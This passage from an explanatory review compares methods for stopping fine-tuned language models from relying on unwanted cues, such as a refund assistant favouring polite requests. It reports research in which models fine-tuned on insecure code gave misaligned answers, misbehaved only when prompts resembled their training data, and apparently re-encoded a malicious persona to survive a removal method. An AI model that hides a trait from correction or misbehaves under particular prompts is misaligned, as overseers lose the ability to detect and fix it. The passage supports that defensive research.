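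GRASP's developers made these comparisons and appear to have used CAFT's published figures, so the training conditions may have differed. A count of zero in 800 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, even assuming the answers are independent. More importantly, the 800 answers came from eight ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, models that did well on such questions misbehaved when the prompt resembled their training data, and GRASP would need to pass a test with prompts of that kind.

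### Telling the model which feature to use

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, train a model to use or ignore a feature on request. Their method, Focus Instruction Tuning, adds an instruction to each training example and changes the correct answer to match. In one dataset they inserted the word "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into film reviews and assigned the first to negative sentiment and the second to positive. A favourable review containing "Pineapple" then had these training labels:

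| Instruction | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Positive |
| Focus on the sentiment | Positive |
| Ignore the keywords | Positive |
| Focus on the keywords | Negative |

In a language-inference experiment, models trained on government documents, fiction and travel writing still scored over 80% on three new genres when told to ignore genre or to focus on the relation between the sentences. In another experiment, the models learned to ignore six kinds of social stereotype and did about as well on three kinds absent from training. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

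The shop could not apply this method to its existing logs. "Ignore courtesy" and "decide by courtesy" would produce the same label for every request, so the logs would not train the assistant to distinguish them. Lamb and colleagues avoided this by making the keywords agree with the true sentiment only half the time, so the method had no spurious correlation to overcome in their training data. The method also teaches the model the unwanted rule and relies on an instruction to stop the model from using it.

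### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table come from different tasks and are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Must developers know the cue? | Measured cost in wanted behaviour | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Yes | Accuracy on data like the biased training set: 95.7% → 94.8% | Classification |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | No | Same measure: 95.7% → 95.3% | Classification |
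| Interpolation | No, but the data must contain exceptions | MultiNLI accuracy: 84.9% → 84.6% | Classification |
| CAFT | Yes | Insecure code: 93.9% → 84.8% or 87.3% | Open-ended responses |
| GRASP | No | Insecure code: 93.9% → 92.3% | Open-ended responses |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | Yes | Llama's instruction-following score out of 5: 3.51 → 3.45, not significant | Classification and multiple choice |

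Some of the small performance losses depend on the dataset. On FDCL18, another text-classification dataset, interpolation raised accuracy on the exceptions from 35.6% to 61.2% but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 78.8%. The figures for CAFT and GRASP measure how much each method preserved the model's ability to write insecure code, which was the "wanted" skill in those tests but is itself a fault.

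GRASP's third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the posts leaned politically right. The model's score for right-leaning answers on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary training and to 0.397 with GRASP. Both kinds of training made the model's financial advice worse. Its score for substance fell from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary training and to 0.99 with GRASP, which the paper reports as an improvement over ordinary training.

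Methods built for classification don't transfer easily to open-ended responses. Interpolation, for instance, needs two examples with the same label, and two free-text replies seldom share one. The shop could use "refund" and "refuse" as labels, but it would find it harder to decide which replies share a tone. Of the methods in the table, only CAFT and GRASP have results reported here for open-ended responses, mostly on misalignment.

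### Whether reliance moves to another cue

A common objection is that suppressing one cue only makes the model rely on another. Li and others (2023) reported this effect in image classifiers and compared it to Whac-A-Mole. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists the interaction between several shortcuts as a topic for future research.

In Alavi's linear model, reducing reliance on one cue can worsen performance on some cases even if reliance on the other cues stays the same. Suppose the refund policy contributes 2 points toward the right decision. The cue "Please" is worth 3 points and "Kind regards" is worth 2.5, and a cue's points are subtracted when it misleads. The assistant is right if the total is above zero.

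| Request | Total with both cues in use | Total after removing reliance on "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only "please" misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only "Kind regards" misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 |

After the change, the assistant gets the third kind of request wrong. "Please" had been cancelling out the influence of "Kind regards", which has no more weight than before. Even so, the worst total rises from −3.5 to −0.5, and removing "Kind regards" as well would bring every total to 2. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on others. Developers can also stop looking for cues before they have found them all, once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined.

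In simulations, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 combinations of cues and groups. Neural networks trained on images showed similar patterns. Language models might behave differently, because they can change how they represent a feature as well as how much weight they give it.

One result in the GRASP paper may show a language model regaining its reliance on an unwanted feature by encoding it differently. The paper tested a version of the method that found the unwanted direction from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. Misaligned answers rose from 1.0% of all answers after one pass through the insecure code to 9.8% after two. The paper suggests that the model had found new directions in which to encode the malicious persona. But the model's rate of insecure code also rose, from 78.8% to 93.6%, so it may simply have learned less of everything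 after one pass. With the unlabelled version, the model gave no misaligned answers after two or three passes.

Older work on language inference gives little reason to expect one remedy to cover every cue. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) found that the best of several methods reduced multiple biases but not all. The usual tests can also miss the problem, because good results on data without a known shortcut don't establish that a model uses features relevant to the task (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). After removing "please", the shop should therefore repeat the four-cell test with "Kind regards" and other likely cues, and check that the effect of legitimacy has grown.
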